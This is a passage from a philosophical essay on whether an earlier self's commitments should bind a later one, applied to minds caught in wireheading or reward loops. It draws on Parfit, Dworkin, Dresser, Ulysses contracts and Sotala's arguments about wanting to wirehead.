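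A waiting period for edits to a mind's desires would be harmful if it also applied to leaving a reward loop. A trapped mind might have one clear hour in a century and ask to have its old desires back. If the change took a year, the mind would have plenty of time to cancel the request. Leaving should therefore be immediate, but then the software must distinguish an edit that leads out of a loop from one that leads into another.

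## Whether an earlier self may bind a later one

These safeguards all overrule what a mind will want later, and the mind may object. Suppose the architect makes her sister promise to switch off the bliss device after a year, whatever the architect says then. A year later the architect is in bliss and asks her sister to leave it on. Her sister now has two requests from the same woman and can grant only one.

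The economist Thomas Schelling describes this kind of conflict in *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, where what someone prefers when deciding differs from what they preferred beforehand. His examples include panicking and going on spending binges. Most people would side with the earlier preference in these cases, but the definition doesn't imply that either preference is better.

When the architect asked for the promise, the device hadn't yet affected her judgement, and she could still compare it with the buildings and friends she cared about. A year later she knows what the bliss is like, and she is the one who will lose it if her sister keeps the promise.

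### The nobleman and his wife

Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

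Normally, someone who has received a promise can release the person who made it, whatever the promise was. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order. If he later tells them to retreat, they should retreat. But a release may not count if something is clouding the judgement of the person giving it. If a friend has made you promise never to give them cigarettes, their begging for one doesn't release you, because addiction clouds judgement. Parfit thinks extreme pain can do the same, and so can extraordinary temptation, such as Odysseus felt when he was tied to the mast and heard the Sirens.

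The cigarette example fits Portenoy's patient, who demanded her stimulator back, but not the Russian, who is thinking clearly when he changes his mind. His wife can believe that she must still refuse him only if she thinks she promised someone else, his earlier self, who no longer exists and so can't release her. Parfit finds this a natural way to think about someone whose character has changed a great deal.

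Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that Parfit also thinks one self can't bind another by a promise. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man was giving away someone else's land. His wife has probably changed too, so she may no longer be the self who made the promise. She may not be his wife either, since marriage vows are promises and usually end when a spouse dies.

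The same difficulty arises for the architect. If the device has turned her into a new self, her sister made the promise to someone who no longer exists, and that person had no right to decide how the new self should live. If she is still the same self, she can release her sister from the promise unless the bliss has clouded her judgement. The state of the architect's judgement therefore matters more than whether she is a new self.

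Parfit also argues for interfering on grounds that don't depend on promises. He compares our future selves to future generations, who can't defend themselves against what we do now. A boy who starts smoking, hardly caring that he may suffer for it fifty years later, imposes a risk on his later self that it would be wrong to impose on anyone else. Parfit concludes that we should prevent seriously imprudent acts, by force if necessary, though he accepts that people learn from their own mistakes and that outsiders find it harder to recognise those mistakes. This is a good reason to stop someone from entering a loop of empty craving, but a much weaker reason to keep them out of a blissful one, since the later self would probably be grateful for it.

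Parfit also finds it plausible that a commitment weakens as a person becomes less closely connected to the self who made it. In that case, an instruction a mind gave at thirty would carry little weight at five thousand, even if the mind had never used a device. A long-lived mind could renew its instructions every few decades, so that the latest ones always came from a self much like the one that might enter a loop.

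### Margo's paintings

Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease, painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in a seemingly random order. Andrew Firlik, a medical student who met her, thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) describes how the philosopher Ronald Dworkin used her as an example. Dworkin asks us to imagine that, before she became ill, Margo signed a document refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia. In his example, she now needs such treatment and is plainly enjoying her life.

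Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, would follow the document. He thinks we should respect people's choices because this lets them shape their lives by their own values, not because they know best what is good for them. We let people smoke, for example, even when they agree that smoking is bad for them. A person with serious dementia can no longer shape their life in this way, so the last decision they made while they could should stand, even if they now plead to live. Dworkin admits that this is austere and that there may be good reasons to give in to the pleas, but he thinks doing so would violate the person's autonomy.

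In later work he distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying an afternoon, from critical interests, which concern what a person thinks would make their life a good one. He thought a person could still have a critical interest after they had stopped understanding it. For example, a sailor who cared about preserving a wooden boat still has an interest in its preservation after he dies.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard instructions to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy life and take part in it. Her *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018) adds that people often overestimate how bad an illness or injury will be, and that many patients adapt to a life they once dreaded. They may also have forgotten the values behind their instructions. Nancy Rhoden replied to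 Dresser that considering only the present patient treats her as if she had never been competent, according to The Hastings Center's *Ethical Perspectives on Advance Directives for Dementia*.

Less is at stake in the architect's case, because following her instructions would return her to her earlier life, whereas following Margo's would let a contented woman die. Dresser's strongest objection therefore doesn't apply here, but her point about prediction does, since the architect may have misjudged how empty a year of bliss would seem.

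The length of the loop also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes two arguments that depend on dementia being a short part of a life. Jeff McMahan favours the earlier self partly because it belongs to the longer and more unified part of the life. Agnieszka Jaworska, who often favours the later self, says that senility at the end can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life. If the architect lived for 300 years before using the device and spent 10,000 years on it, the loop would be 97 per cent of her life. McMahan's point about length would then favour the self in the loop, and Jaworska could no longer say that the damage was limited.

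In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) suggests a test that doesn't depend on length. A person has truly revised a value only if they can still understand what they used to care about and why. He imagines Ms Bell, who has dementia and happily gives away heirlooms she once badly wanted to keep in the family. When her daughter reminds her of this, she jokes and changes the subject. If she can no longer reflect on why the heirlooms mattered, her old wish still counts towards what is good for her, alongside her pleasure in giving them away.

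The architect's sister could ask her why she used to care about designing buildings. If the architect can explain it and give reasons for no longer caring, she has probably changed her mind. If she can only say that the device feels wonderful, she seems to have lost the value without revising it. But a clever wirehead could recite convincing reasons. Franklin-Hall also offers the test as a way to work out what is good for a person, not as a complete rule for what others should do.

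### Ulysses contracts

Margo can't recover, but some psychiatric patients lose their judgement and regain it many times. Someone with bipolar disorder might, while well, ask doctors to treat them during their next manic episode even if they refuse at the time. This is called a Ulysses contract, after the Roman name for Odysseus. Dresser analysed the idea in a 1982 law article. Dutch law has recognised such arrangements since 2008. Washington State lets people write mental health instructions that they can't revoke while incapacitated. These can include consent to a hospital stay of up to 14 days.

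One of Dworkin's examples shows why the condition about incapacity matters. A Jehovah's Witness signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. After an accident, he needs blood and begs for it. Dworkin thinks that if the man is still competent, the doctors should give him the blood, even if they are sure he will be appalled the next day, but that they should refuse if the accident has temporarily deranged him. Dworkin considers giving in to a great temptation a person's own choice, as long as they keep the general ability to live by their convictions.

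Parfit's exception is wider, because he thinks extraordinary temptation can cloud judgement by itself. This difference could decide what happens to someone in a reward loop. Portenoy's patient understood her situation well enough to ask for help, so she may have had the general ability that Dworkin requires. If she did, her demand to have the stimulator back would prevail under Dworkin's view, while Parfit's exception would allow her family to keep it from her.

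Parfit's position seems better in her case, since keeping the device from her for a while would have done her far less harm than refusing blood does to someone who needs it. But it could be abused, because a guardian who could dismiss any strong wish as temptation could overrule almost anything a person wanted.

### Can anyone be wrong about not wanting to wirehead?

People who side with the later self sometimes argue that someone who refuses to wirehead would want it if they knew what it felt like. Kaj Sotala (2010), in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, rejects this. Wanting and liking are separate, so a device could make its user enjoy every minute and still want it to stop. Whether a wirehead wants to continue depends on how the device works. If it makes someone want to continue, it has changed their preferences, but that doesn't show the earlier ones were mistaken.

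Sotala's best example is the "anti-wirehead", a person rewired to feel excruciating pain and to want it to continue. If the pain stopped, they would compulsively try to get it back. Hardly anyone would conclude that this person had been wrong not to want the pain before the rewiring.

The example is convincing, and it means that a wirehead's wish to continue is poor evidence that wireheading is good for them. But the claim that people can't be wrong about what they want is too strong. One reader described refusing sushi, trying it at a friend's urging, and then eating it all the time. It seems natural to say that such a person was wrong not to want it. Another reader replied that someone who refuses sushi wrongly expects to dislike it, whereas someone who refuses to wirehead may correctly expect to enjoy it immensely.

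Sotala accepts that people can be wrong about what they will like. In the discussion, someone imagines choosing red ice cream over blue for its colour, then hearing from a reliable adviser that they would prefer the taste of the blue. Sotala would switch too, but says this wouldn't change the underlying preference for nice ice cream. Someone who wanted the best possible life that didn't involve wireheading would have no reason to switch to wireheading, however good it felt.

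The architect could therefore be mistaken if she refused the device because she thought bliss would become dull. If she refused because she would rather design concert halls, learning how good the bliss felt wouldn't show that she was wrong. A hedonist would say that she was wrong about what is good for her, but trying the device can't settle that dispute about well-being.

### Binding too well

A device that keeps a mind out of a loop can also stop it from changing its plans for good reasons. *Contract & the Problem of Fickle People* (2018) points out that promises help people build their own agency but also limit what they can do later. Someone who has promised to pick up a friend can't spend the afternoon reading, even if they decide reading would be better. That loss is small, but a permanent promise could keep a long-lived mind from something better for thousands of years.

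Carter gives an example of a change that few people would want to prevent. At eighteen, Carter sang in a band and was certain that life would be incomplete without a chance at a career in music. Years later, Carter had noticed how bad the band was and had given up that belief. With a perfect commitment device, Carter at eighteen might have made this change impossible.

A ban on wireheading could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the architect, at thirty, permanently forbids any change to her moods. At four hundred she becomes severely depressed, and a small adjustment would cure her. The software that enforces the ban can't distinguish this from a request for endless bliss. Dworkin's theory offers some protection, because he thinks a past decision has authority only if the person was contemplating the circumstances they are now in, and the architect wasn't thinking about depression. But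 a ban that covered only the devices she knew about at thirty would be useless against most of those invented later.

One solution is to let someone else make exceptions. The Russian nearly did this, since his wife could consent to revoking the document, but he made her promise that she never would. If he had asked her to refuse only if he had become greedy, she could have consented for a good reason, such as a discovery that the gift would leave the peasants with ruinous debts.

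### Asking again outside the loop

Instead of a permanent ban, a mind could arrange for someone to switch off the device at fixed intervals, let the mind recover, and ask whether it wanted to go back. A 1976 New Jersey ruling, quoted in Dresser's *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients* (2004), uses a hypothetical version of this. Under the ruling, doctors and families should choose what the patient would choose if "miraculously lucid for an interval" and aware of their condition. They have to guess the patient's answer, but an emulation's friends might be able to ask.

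Reliable release would make trying a device much less risky. Suppose a year of bliss is worth 10, a year of ordinary life 5 and a year of empty craving 0. A hedonist should then try a permanent device only if it is more likely to produce bliss than craving. But if they have 1,000 years to live, someone will release them after a year, and they can then tell which state they were in, they would lose 5 from a bad result and gain 5,000 from a good one. They should try the device even if the chance of bliss is only about 0.1 per cent. If the release has a 1 per cent chance of failing permanently, the chance of bliss needs to be about 1.1 per cent.

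The difficulty is deciding what state to return the mind to. Switching off the current may not be enough, because the craving could remain. Sotala's anti-wirehead, for example, would ask to go back to the pain. Restoring a copy from before the loop would remove the craving, but that copy has never experienced the loop and would presumably refuse it, which only repeats the earlier self's opinion. A useful release would have to remove the craving, restore the mind's ability to care about other things, and keep its memories of the loop.

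Even those memories might not help much. Sotala points out that remembering happiness doesn't make a person as happy as they were at the time, and may leave them feeling longing, sorrow or nothing at all. The released architect might know that she spent a century in bliss but no longer appreciate how good it was.

The release also has to last long enough. Dworkin denies that a patient who is occasionally lucid, but wants something different each time, has autonomy "periodically", because autonomy requires the ability to give structure to a continuing life. A mind that woke for an hour every century would have little chance to do that. It might need a year or more to see its friends, start some work and find out whether it still cared about either. Spending one year in every hundred outside the loop would reduce its time in bliss by about 1 per cent, and spending one year in every ten outside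 would reduce it by 10 per cent.

But more frequent releases would get a mind out sooner. If it had a 10 per cent chance of deciding to leave for good at each release, it would stay about 1,000 years on average with a release every century, or 100 years with one every decade.

If the architect had recovered, understood what she used to value, remembered the bliss and still wanted to return, her consent would carry much more weight than a request from inside the loop. Her sister would have little reason to hold her to the original promise, though an objective-list theorist could still think she was making a terrible mistake. Her consent still shouldn't last forever, because the self who gave it might be ten thousand years out of date by the time anyone asked again.
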